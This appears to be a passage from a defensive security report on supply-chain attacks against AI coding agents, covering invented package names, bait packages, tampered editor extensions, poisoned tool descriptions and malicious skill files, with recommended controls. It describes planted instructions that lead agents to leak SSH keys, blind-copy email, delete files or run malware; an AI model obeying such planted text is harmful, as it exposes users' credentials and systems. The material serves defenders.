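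The rates now run from 3.6 percent of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best of these models does no better than the best in the 2025 study, but the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer an outlier. Churilov didn't test smaller open models, which may still do worse.

Every model invented package names at a higher rate in Python (4.4 to 6.0 percent) than in JavaScript (1.7 to 2.9 percent). Python teams face a further risk because pip's defaults are looser than npm's.

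A related problem in Python is that a module's import name can differ from the name of the package that provides it. For example, "import yaml" loads a module from the package PyYAML. If an agent sees an error about a missing module and installs a package with the module's name, it gets whatever somebody has registered under that name. Churilov doesn't count a name as invented if it appears only in import statements and maps to a real package, so the published rates don't include cases where an agent later installs a package by its import name.

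The five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could target users of several providers, but an outsider can't register all of them. For instance, four of the 16 npm names belong to an organisation's reserved namespace.

Invented package names can also spread through text. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido described react-codeshift, an npm package that didn't exist. The name blends two real tools for rewriting JavaScript, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It appeared in skill files that a model wrote and people copied into other repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. An agent following one of the copied files would try to install react-codeshift even if its own model would never have invented the name, so measuring how often models invent names won't account for these installs.

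### How often attackers register them

An invented name is harmless until someone registers it. Until then the installation fails, and the agent tries something else.

Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1 percent) within about six months. Churilov's list of shared names was also public by mistake from April until November, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. In the main comparison, people had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect, though with samples this small the study could have detected only a large one.

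For a rough estimate from these numbers, suppose a team's agents mention 1,000 packages a month and invent 4 percent of them, or 40 names. If people register about 1 percent of such names within six months, about 0.4 of the 40 will become real packages in that time. Churilov's lowest and highest overall rates give a range of about 0.4 to 0.5.

The number of infections could be much lower than 0.4 a month, because most of the registered packages may be harmless. Researchers and defenders register names too. Of Churilov's 25 packages, one carried malware, two were empty, and nobody inspected the contents of the other 22.

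The estimate also treats the 40 mentions as 40 different names. Models repeat names, so there could be far fewer. If one name accounts for half the mentions, the team will usually have no exposure, but will have a lot if an attacker registers that name. An attacker would presumably pick names that come up often, which the 1 percent figure doesn't account for.

Churilov also collected only one answer to each prompt, and left out agents, which can search the registry before installing and see an error if a package is missing. Agents might invent fewer names, or recover from most of the ones they invent.

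The study's definition of an invented name could push the estimate in the other direction. The researchers counted a name as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model produced it. A name that an attacker had already registered therefore counted as a real package, even though an agent would install the malware on its first attempt. Churilov provides some evidence that this happens, since at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed. npm now holds 13 of those names with placeholder packages so that attackers can't reuse them.

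Invented package names look like a real but modest risk, and there is much less evidence of harm from them than from hijacked releases. They are also easier to defend against, because a new name is visible before anything is installed.

### Packages built to be chosen

A malicious package can also have a real name and do something useful. ReversingLabs found bait packages like this on npm, in a campaign it calls PromptMink and links to a North Korean hacking group. The packages offered tools for cryptocurrency developers, with documentation written to appeal to language models as well as people. The malware was in a separate dependency, so if npm removed that dependency, the attackers could replace it and keep the bait packages online with their history.

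ReversingLabs also found a February 2026 commit that added one of the campaign's packages to a crypto-trading project and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. This shows that a model helped write the change, but not who chose the package, because a developer may have asked for it by name.

PromptMink is harder to defend against than an invented package name because the package exists, works, and has documentation that matches what the agent is looking for. An agent that judges the package by its documentation is relying on text the attacker wrote. Some attackers also use skill files to steer the agent's choice.

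### Controls and where they fail

The table shows how the usual controls would have fared against the AsyncAPI releases, the keyv worm, and an invented package name that an attacker has already registered. It assumes each control is working and nobody has bypassed it.

| Control | AsyncAPI releases | keyv worm | Registered invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile, with exact installs | Stops it if the locked version is clean | Stops it if the locked version is clean | No help, because the package is new |
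| Three-day minimum release age | Stops it | Probably stops it | Helps only for the first three days |
| Install scripts blocked | No help | Stops it at install, but not in an infected repository | Helps only if the malware uses a script |
| Valid provenance required | No help | No help | Little help, because attackers can build from their own repository |
| Approved list of names | No help | No help | Stops it |
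| Approved list of names and versions | Stops it if nobody approved the bad version | Stops it if nobody approved the bad version | Stops it |
| Check of a new package's name and age | No help | No help | Catches some |

**Lockfiles** work best in build pipelines, where the npm ci command installs exactly the versions in the lockfile and fails if the lockfile doesn't match the project. An agent on a developer's machine will more often run a plain install or an update, either of which can change the lockfile. If that happens during an attack, the lockfile will preserve the malicious version. CloudSEK advised dforge-mcp users to treat a lockfile containing the bad version as a warning sign in itself. Lockfile changes are long and reviewers tend to skim them, so a team could have its pipeline flag any package or version an agent adds.

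**A minimum release age** makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set number of days. Microsoft recommends using npm's setting for this, which requires npm 11.10.0 or later. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the AsyncAPI releases, which were on npm for about four hours. The malicious version of dforge-mcp was the latest version for less than 36 minutes.

The AsyncAPI timeline suggests that waiting to install new packages would still work if everyone did it. An outside researcher warned the project about 40 minutes after the first malicious packages appeared, and a researcher from Aikido followed 40 minutes later. Security firms scan new releases as they come out, so they can find malware without an ordinary user having to be infected first. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes another check, in which maintainers can approve a staged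 release only after npm has scanned it for malware.

The wait doesn't help if nobody finds the malware before the wait is over. The AsyncAPI attacker had switched off the functions most likely to be noticed, and a more patient attacker could leave everything off for a week. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions. A person should approve them, because an agent may believe an attacker's claim that an update is urgent.

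A minimum age of a few days is also too short for packages the project has never used. Among the unpublished names in Churilov's study that people later registered, the median time to registration was 89 days. By the time an agent invents the same name again, the attacker's package may be weeks or months old. A minimum age of several days makes sense for new releases of familiar packages, and one of several months for packages new to the team, though PromptMink's bait could stay available long enough to pass either threshold.

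**Blocking install scripts** takes little effort and would have closed off the keyv worm's main way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that the Red Hat releases also ran a script before installation finished, so blocking scripts would have stopped them too. It offers no protection once the agent imports the package. Developers may also get used to approving scripts whenever an installation fails, and an agent might approve them on its own to get the build working.

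**An approved list** is the strongest control against bad choices by the agent, because an invented name won't be on it. But a list of names alone wouldn't have stopped any of the year's hijacked releases. Korolevski notes that the same four AsyncAPI packages had already been compromised in November 2025. Any team that used them would have had them on its list both times. The list has to specify versions or be combined with a minimum release age.

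Reviewing packages takes someone's time. If a developer's agents really install 350 packages a month, that's about 16 every working day. Most will be packages the team already uses, so only new names need a decision, but a reviewer who gets several requests a day may start approving them without looking. Teams can reduce the number of requests by approving common packages in advance and telling the agent to prefer packages the project already has.

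Checking a new package before installing it should involve more than confirming that it exists. That check rejects an invented name while it is unregistered and harmless, but accepts it once an attacker has registered it. It is more useful to check the package's age, its download count and whether its repository looks genuine, though attackers can inflate downloads and build a convincing repository.

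Checking the spelling can catch some invented package names. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one character away from a real package, so a tool could check whether the agent meant that one. Allowing two characters would match 81 of the 104, but Churilov considers that test almost meaningless. The registries contain millions of names, and nearly any short word is close to one of them. A list of known malicious packages would also miss some attacks. When CloudSEK published its report on dforge-mcp, 11 days after the attack, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory about it.

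The most reliable place to enforce these rules is a package proxy, a server between the team's machines and the public registries that delivers only the packages the rules allow. The agent's sandbox must also block direct access to npm and PyPI so that the agent can't bypass the proxy. A setting in the project's npm configuration is less reliable, because an agent that can edit files and run commands can change or override it. An instruction in AGENTS.md to check a package's age is weaker still, because the agent may forget it or misjudge the result.

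A proxy can apply the minimum release age, the approved list and the age limit for new packages to both developers and agents, for Python and JavaScript. A team that can't run a proxy yet can improve its security most quickly by requiring releases to be several days old and blocking install scripts. It should also have a person approve any package the project hasn't used before.

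## Vetting extensions, tool servers and updates to the assistant

Editors download extensions from their own stores, so a proxy for npm and PyPI doesn't control which ones they install. Many editors also update extensions automatically, so a team may approve an extension in January and be running quite different code by June. Many developers install their coding assistant as an extension, which gives attackers a good reason to tamper with extensions.

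### Why an extension needs its own controls

Permission prompts, Claude Code's auto mode and the sandbox around shell commands don't restrain an extension, because it has the editor's permissions and can act without the agent. Software blogger Vivian Voss points out that an extension's code starts when the developer opens a project folder.

On May 18, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension with over 2.2 million installations, on Microsoft's marketplace. The security firm StepSecurity found that this version fetched and ran a credential stealer within seconds of a developer opening any project. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) cites reporting that the extension played a part in the theft of data from GitHub.

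Download counts gave little idea of the damage. Microsoft and Open VSX, an open extension registry, initially reported 28 and 41 downloads of the bad version, according to VPNCentral's *Compromised Nx Console extension stole developer and cloud secrets*. Two days after the attack, Nx's analytics had registered about 6,000 activations from VS Code. The stores' counters may have missed automatic updates. A team should check its own machines rather than rely on a low public figure.

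### The tampered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension (versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313) for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor estimates that up to 5,000 users were affected, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure (CNA, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*).

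The attacker had added code to the start of the extension's main file and left the rest looking normal. When the editor loaded the file, the code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine over SSH, a standard protocol for remote access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*. It then tried to open a tunnel to the attacker's server, retrying about once a minute, and installed startup items so that it would survive a reboot. It also sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker would have known from the names which machines were worth returning to.

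The attacker probably couldn't log in to most machines. Turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, and the code also had bugs. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains that the Windows version tried to run its setup through a Unix shell that standard Windows doesn't have. A Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login was still open to the attacker.

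Phorion, a Mac security firm, was the first to notice suspicious activity on users' machines, according to a Russian report, *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026). The discovery therefore came from watching what computers did after installation.

For two weeks nobody outside Cursor knew how the attacker had got in. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that Cursor published its explanation on November 13. Cursor had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for it, and Fireworks exposed the key. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key gave access to a storage area containing records of old coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of those records included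 credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these credentials to enter Cursor's internal tools and steal more data.

Cursor noticed the intrusion, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker already had a credential for publishing to the marketplace. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's statement that the attacker used this credential to put the altered copies directly on the cache that serves the marketplace.

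The usual advice to check the publisher would have failed here. Phorion's chief technology officer said the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace, and users would have seen Anthropic's name. But the attacker had bypassed Anthropic and altered what the store delivered. Cursor also updates extensions automatically by default, as *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes, so many of the people affected may have received the malicious version without deciding to install anything that day.

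### Whether Open VSX served it too

Early reports placed the malicious copy on Open VSX, which would have exposed users of several other editors. Phorion initially said it had found the package there. Coin-Turk's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu* reports that another research group, OpenSourceMalware, said it had confirmed the malicious code in the Open VSX copy of version 2.1.313.

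Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this on October 30, and Phorion corrected its report the same day to name Cursor's marketplace instead. Cursor had named only its own marketplace in its notice from the start, and later wrote in its incident report that Open VSX was not compromised. Microsoft found no malicious copy in its own marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

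Cursor's account is the most convincing because it explains how the files reached users, and a company has little reason to take sole blame for a fault it shares with an outside registry. OpenSourceMalware's claim remains unexplained, although Cursor's marketplace draws on Open VSX, so researchers could easily have confused the two. Anyone who installed the extension from Open VSX that day can still check for the attacker's key in a few minutes.

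### Which store serves the editor

VS Code downloads extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. Microsoft's terms allow only its own products to use that store, so editors built on VS Code's open-source code, such as Cursor and Windsurf, rely on Open VSX. Cursor users get Open VSX extensions through Cursor's marketplace, which adds another company to the supply chain.

Microsoft's extension marketplace and Open VSX have separate rules about who owns a name, so the same name can belong to different publishers. The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes how Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions. Some of these didn't exist on Open VSX, and anyone could have claimed their names. The security firm Koi registered several of them to keep attackers out, and its empty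 PostgreSQL extension was installed at least 500 times. The three companies have since fixed the problem.

Switching editors may carry the same risk. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports importing extensions from VS Code and receiving a malicious one from Open VSX with the same name as the original. The account is unconfirmed, but it fits what Koi found.

In one week of summer 2026, someone published 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX under the names of real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* reports that 19 collected details of the repository open in the editor. Their listings disclosed most of this collection as telemetry. Manifold checked the listings against the code and found one false statement, which concerned the most sensitive data the extensions sent, so even a developer or agent who read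 the description carefully would have been misled.

The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, announced in October 2025 that it would scan extensions at publication. The counterfeits appeared nine months later, so scanning evidently misses some.

A high download count or search ranking also doesn't prove that an extension is genuine. In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language, from Open VSX. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, the fake had 54,000 downloads, compared with 61,000 for the original, and ranked above it in search results, probably because the fake had been updated more recently.

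Microsoft's store has had its own failures, including Nx Console. In January 2026 someone published an "AI coding assistant" there for Moltbot, a popular personal agent that had no official VS Code extension. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) reports that the extension installed remote-access software whenever the editor started. Switching stores would therefore help only with particular attacks. Knowing which store the team uses matters more, because a warning about one may not apply to another.

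### Tools whose public source is clean

Developers also install companion programs for their agents, and these often need access to the agent's account. One was codexui-android, an npm package that provided a working web interface for OpenAI's Codex and had more than 29,000 weekly downloads. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports that about a month after the package launched, an update on npm began stealing users' Codex login tokens, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean.

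A developer who reviewed the GitHub repository would not have found the malicious code, because npm distributes whatever the publisher uploads, even if it differs from the repository. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, who discovered the theft, says one of the stolen tokens doesn't expire, so an attacker could keep using the account indefinitely. An Android app from the same publisher, with more than 50,000 downloads, ran the npm package internally and sent the credentials to the same server.

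Provenance is more useful here than it was against the year's hijacked releases. To get a valid provenance record, a malicious publisher generally has to put the harmful code, or the step that fetches it, in the repository, where a reviewer could find it.

A fake copy of the assistant can also be convincing. In October 2025 the security firm Safety found a fake Claude Code package on npm that contained all the real files plus three others, which intercepted the user's prompts and login data. MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025) notes that npm doesn't verify the repository link on a package's page, so the fake could display Anthropic's. Comparing the fake with the genuine package would have exposed the extra files.

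### The Amazon Q compromise of 2025

In July 2025 an outsider added a malicious prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the attack to a GitHub token in the project's build configuration with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and Amazon shipped that code in version 1.84.0 on July 17. The code was meant to start the Q agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented it from running. Amazon released a clean version about a week later.

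An attacker who can ship any code doesn't need a model, since an ordinary program could have deleted the same files. But a malware scanner might not flag an extension that only starts its publisher's own agent. Checking the store and the publisher would not have helped either, because Amazon itself had published the release.

### Tool servers that change or mislead

A local tool server needs the same checks as any other program the team installs. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and can't read the developer's disk directly, but it receives whatever the agent sends it. Either kind can also mislead the model through its tool descriptions.

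A poisoned tool description contains instructions that serve the attacker. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in Cursor in April 2025 with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read the user's private SSH key and pass it to the tool as an extra argument. The approval window showed a simplified version of the request, which looked like harmless addition.

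The attack can work even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. The descriptions from all connected servers are usually in the same prompt, so text from one server can change how the agent uses another. In a second Invariant demonstration, a malicious server's description led the agent to redirect emails it was sending through a trusted server.

A server can also become malicious after the user has approved it. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change during a connection, which legitimate servers need when they add features. If the agent's software asks for approval only once, an attacker can show a harmless tool description at first and replace it later. The operator of a remote server can also change the program itself, and the user has no new version to notice or refuse.

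In September 2025, Koi documented an attack through postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. The first 15 versions were clean, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every message to the publisher's address.

The attack used no planted instruction, so a scanner that checks tool descriptions would have found nothing, and the model had no way to notice the extra recipient. The agent's sandbox would probably not have helped either, because the server was supposed to send email. A team that had pinned one of the first 15 versions would have been safe, as would one that compared each new version with the last.

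Vetting a server says little about the data it returns, since an honest GitHub server will still deliver a stranger's hostile issue.

### A vetting procedure

The first step is to list every editor the team uses, the store it gets extensions from, and the extensions and tool servers installed. Removing the ones nobody needs is the easiest improvement, because each one adds a publisher whose account an attacker might steal. A team could also install its assistant from the vendor and run it only in the terminal. Claude Code users who did this were not exposed on October 29, though the terminal program also has updates to manage.

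For each remaining extension, the team should get the full identifier from the vendor's website instead of searching the store. Manifold recommends that automated installs stop whenever Open VSX warns that a publisher is unverified. This is especially important for agents, which may install an extension by name without seeing its page. These checks catch imitations, but not a genuine listing that an attacker has altered.

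Delaying updates is the best defence against altered listings. Cursor lets users turn off automatic updates, and waiting one day would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension. Amazon Q's bad release was available for about a week, so a longer wait is safer if the team can tolerate it.

Urgent security fixes should be exempt from any delay on updates here, as they are for packages. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes a flaw in the genuine Claude Code extension that let malicious websites connect to it and potentially run commands. A team that delayed the fix would have stayed exposed, so somebody should read the vendor's security notices.

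eSecurity Planet's *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Deploys ScreenConnect RAT* recommends an approved list of extensions, and VS Code has a setting that lets an organisation enforce one. As with packages, the list should specify versions, but even a version number isn't proof of what is in the file. An attacker who controls a store's cache could replace the file and leave the number unchanged, so a team with strict requirements should keep its own copy of each approved extension and install from that.

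Comparing a package with its source is slower, and few teams could do it for everything. Published extensions are often compressed into one long file that barely resembles the source. It is usually easier to compare a release with the previous one, or with the same version from another official channel. In the Claude Code case, comparing the two channels' versions should have shown the extra code at the start of the main file. The effort is most worthwhile for small companion tools that handle login tokens and don't come from a well-known company, such as codexui-android.

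The team should run a fixed version of each tool server locally where possible and give it a token that covers only what the task requires. The agent's software should ask for approval again whenever a tool's description changes. It is best to use remote servers only from companies that already hold the data, since the team can't inspect the code those servers run.

The agent must not be able to edit the list of approved extensions and tool servers. The security firm Forever Security found an instruction file on a customer's computer written to make Codex register a tool server chosen by the attacker. VS Code can install extensions from the command line, so an agent with shell access can add one unless an organisation-wide setting prevents it.

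Some bad releases will pass all of these checks. Sharma argues that security software should notice within seconds when a coding extension plants SSH keys, and Phorion's discovery partly supports watching behaviour. Manifold also suggests alerting when an editor contacts a recently registered domain soon after starting.

### After exposure

Uninstalling a malicious extension, or updating it, may leave the attacker's access in place. Version 2.1.314 of the Claude Code extension did not remove what the tampered versions had installed. Cursor's and Phorion's advice for that incident suggests the following order for similar cases:

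1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but keep its logs.
2. Look for anything the malware left outside the extension's folder. After the Claude Code incident, this meant startup items and an SSH key labelled "svc-telemetry". Cursor has published clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows.
3. Check whether anyone used the access. Phorion suggests searching the SSH logs for logins with the planted key that appear to come from the machine itself, because the tunnel makes a remote attacker look local.
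4. From a clean machine, replace every credential the affected one could reach and end its open sessions. Cursor warns that the malware's limited data collection doesn't rule out later theft through the backdoor.
5. Rebuild the machine if any doubt remains.

Deleting codexui-android would not have cancelled the login tokens it had already stolen, so its users also had to revoke them. After an incident with a tool server, the team should revoke the server's token at the service it connects to and review what the server did there. For postmark-mcp, that review had to cover every email the agent had sent since the bad update, because any password or customer record in them had already reached the attacker.

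## Vetting skill files

The checks on packages and extensions look mainly for hostile code, but a malicious skill may contain none. Its main file, SKILL.md, is a page of ordinary prose that the agent follows, so one sentence can do as much harm as a script. Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025. By January 2026, attackers had published more than 150 malicious ones on two marketplaces for coding-agent skills.

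### How a malicious skill works

An agent treats a skill's text as the procedure for a job. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill with instructions to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking or telling the user. A person would probably object to the secrecy, but a model that has loaded the skill for this task has less reason to doubt the instructions.

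A skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions. In the same study, a skill called math-calculator included a script that opened a remote shell for the attacker. For another skill, the attacker copied a genuine 484-line one for PowerPoint files and added three lines telling the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server.

The most common attack method on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, is the fake prerequisite, which is malware presented as a required helper program. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub for *MalSkillBench*, and 607 of them (86.3 percent) used this method. They point out that a malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, while a skill runs in the middle of a task. Reading credentials can then look like setting up a login, and starting an unknown program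 can look like preparing a tool.

Users rarely see everything a skill can do when they approve it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, call the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". In December 2025 the research group Cato CTRL demonstrated it with a skill that claimed to make GIFs but could download and run ransomware. Permission prompts only partly close the gap, because an agent in manual mode asks before it runs a script, but the prompt doesn't list everything the script will do.

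Deleting the skill may not end the attack. A ClawHub skill called project-init changed Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

Guo and colleagues used a model with its refusals removed to write 3,757 malicious skills, then ran each one in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, inside an isolated container. The intended behaviour appeared for 94.5 percent of the skills with malicious code and 75.8 percent of those that relied on instructions alone. Neither figure is a success rate against a well-defended agent, because the generator could rewrite a failed skill up to three times, and the instruction-only figure includes cases where the agent noticed the attack and refused.

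Hiding the instructions made them less effective. Skills whose whole stated purpose disguised the attack passed the test 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for skills that hid instructions in comments or invisible characters. A reviewer who looks only for hidden text will miss the method that works more often. The altered skills that Hao and colleagues tested also read like normal documentation.

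A skill can also steer the agent towards a malicious package, which then carries out the attack. *Trust Me, Import This* notes that human reviewers can often spot an explicit recommendation, but a package name in a code example is easier to overlook. The name may also be there by mistake, as with react-codeshift. A package proxy covers both cases because it screens the package regardless of why the agent requested it.

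### Review time and run time

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated that a skill can pass review and later become malicious without anyone editing it. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reconstructs the demonstration from AIR's report and traces on GitHub, including the pull request and its review. AIR wrote a harmless-looking skill that relied on instructions at a web address, got it into popular marketplaces, and advertised it. After the skill had passed the checks, AIR changed what was at the address.

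*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. It reached 26,000 agents, according to AIR, which sells security products. Whatever the number, a scanner that examines only a skill's files can't catch harmful text that the attacker stores elsewhere and may not have written yet.

ClawHub re-scans every active skill daily to catch skills that become malicious, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). Re-scanning can detect a changed skill file, but if someone changes a page that the file links to, the file itself stays the same.

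Attackers have also changed skill files after publishing them. The security firm Zenity found such a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had built up installs. The attackers then added instructions to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, package manager tokens and much else.

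In August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, in the same statement that launched its own scanning service. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That total doesn't count individual users, and Zenity couldn't say how many the attack harmed. Some of the installs must have happened while the skills were still harmless, and those copies would become dangerous only after an update. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users still have to delete any copies they installed.

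Someone else can also take over a skill without its author's knowledge. The skills.sh command-line tool downloads skills from GitHub, and the site keeps no copies of its own. A stranger who claims a renamed GitHub account's old name may be able to put a different skill at the same address, as with npm's trusted publishing flaw. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory depended on seven repositories open to this attack. The affected skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032.

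The researchers checked only repositories with five or more stars, so the total is probably higher. They kept the account names reserved so no one else could use them. ClawHub distributes its own copies, which reduces this risk, but the original publisher can still upload a malicious update.

### Vulnerable, flagged and malicious

Published figures for the share of skills that are dangerous range from about one in 600 to almost half, mainly because they measure different things. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness or a risky pattern, whether or not anyone meant harm. A flagged skill has set off a scanner. A malicious skill has been confirmed as deliberately harmful.

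The best-known high figure, 26.1 percent, is the share of skills found to be vulnerable. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025 and ran 31,132 of them through a scanner that combined fixed rules with language-model classifiers. They acknowledge that the method can't reliably distinguish malicious code from careless code or from patterns that could merely enable harm. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4 percent, partly because such tools are meant to behave like attacks. The researchers also report that 5.2 percent of all skills had a high-severity pattern, which they say strongly suggests malicious intent.

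A month later, an overlapping team studied the same two marketplaces and reached a much lower figure. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers agreed that 157 were malicious. That is 0.16 percent of all the skills, about one thirtieth of the 5.2 percent in the earlier study. The marketplaces have since removed all 157.

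The researchers call 157 a lower bound because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. They reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9 percent were attacks the test had missed, which would add about 80 malicious skills if the rate held for all unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2 percent contained triggers that never activated during the test. Dormant triggers don't prove malice, but if all of them hid attacks, there would be about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4 percent of the total.

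A single publisher published 85 of the 157 skills. That publisher's skills impersonated 85 brands and shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would be safe. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that one account published more than 300 malicious skills on ClawHub. Two accounts supplied 81 percent of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected, partly because the researchers started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts. Their collection therefore can't show what share of ClawHub is malicious.

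The two studies of confirmed attacks seem to disagree about where the danger lies, probably largely because they classified attacks differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues found 84.2 percent of the flaws in SKILL.md, while Guo and colleagues found very few attacks that tried to manipulate the model's instructions. SKILL.md can include a command that downloads malware. The first team recorded such commands by location and the second by effect. A reviewer should therefore look for commands in SKILL.md as well as in the scripts folder.

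Vendors' figures also need careful reading, because security flaws can be miscounted as malicious payloads. Snyk, a security firm, reports in its *Technical Report* (2026) that it found 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, and that 13.4 percent of the skills had a critical security issue. The title of a Snyk blog post on the same research claims 1,467 malicious payloads. That is 36.8 percent of the skills, the same share that Holzbauer and colleagues cite for security problems such as hard-coded keys, so the title appears to count flaws as attacks. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) gives separate counts for suspicious and malicious skills. Of roughly 900,000 skills, the security firm ESET considered about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious.

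Many of the alarming reports concern ClawHub. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) described hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in February. In November, Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a count by the security firm Acronis. OpenClaw is a general personal agent that people also use for jobs such as managing their finances or controlling their homes. These reports are therefore good evidence of how attackers build malicious skills, but weaker evidence of how often a Claude Code or Codex user will encounter one.

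The TrojanPony campaign is more directly relevant to coding agents. Since July, its operators have copied well-known skills and plug-ins for coding assistants and added words such as "improved" to their names. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the copies mostly do what users expect but also install a password stealer on Windows. AIR counted 487 infected repositories on November 26. These included hundreds of skills, some AI apps, a fake version of a video game, and 20 repositories of a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers stole.

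### Why scanners disagree

Marketplaces scan the skills they list, and the share they flag varies widely. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners had flagged 46.8 percent of skills on ClawHub, 23 percent on skills.sh and 6 percent on SkillsDirectory.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the skills. On ClawHub, 44.1 percent include at least one script, compared with 11.8 to 15.7 percent elsewhere, and scripts give a scanner more to match. But the choice of scanner probably matters more. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on ClawHub and skills.sh, it flagged similar shares of skills, 16.7 and 14.0 percent. ClawHub's own two scanners flagged 36.2 and 41.9 percent of its skills, while the three on skills.sh flagged between 3.8 and 13.8 percent.

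The tools also differ in which skills they flag as dangerous. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five.

Disagreement between scanners is hard to avoid because legitimate and malicious skills often do the same things. A deployment skill has to read cloud credentials, and many useful skills install a helper program. Scanners that match fixed signs, such as known malware, raise few false alarms but miss attacks written as plausible instructions. Scanners that use a language model can check whether an action fits the skill's stated purpose. They catch more attacks but also flag more legitimate skills whose purpose they misjudge.

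Checking the surrounding project clears up many of these alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues compared a sample of 2,887 skills, all rated risky by both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based one, with the GitHub projects they came from. Only 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious. The check costs about one cent per skill.

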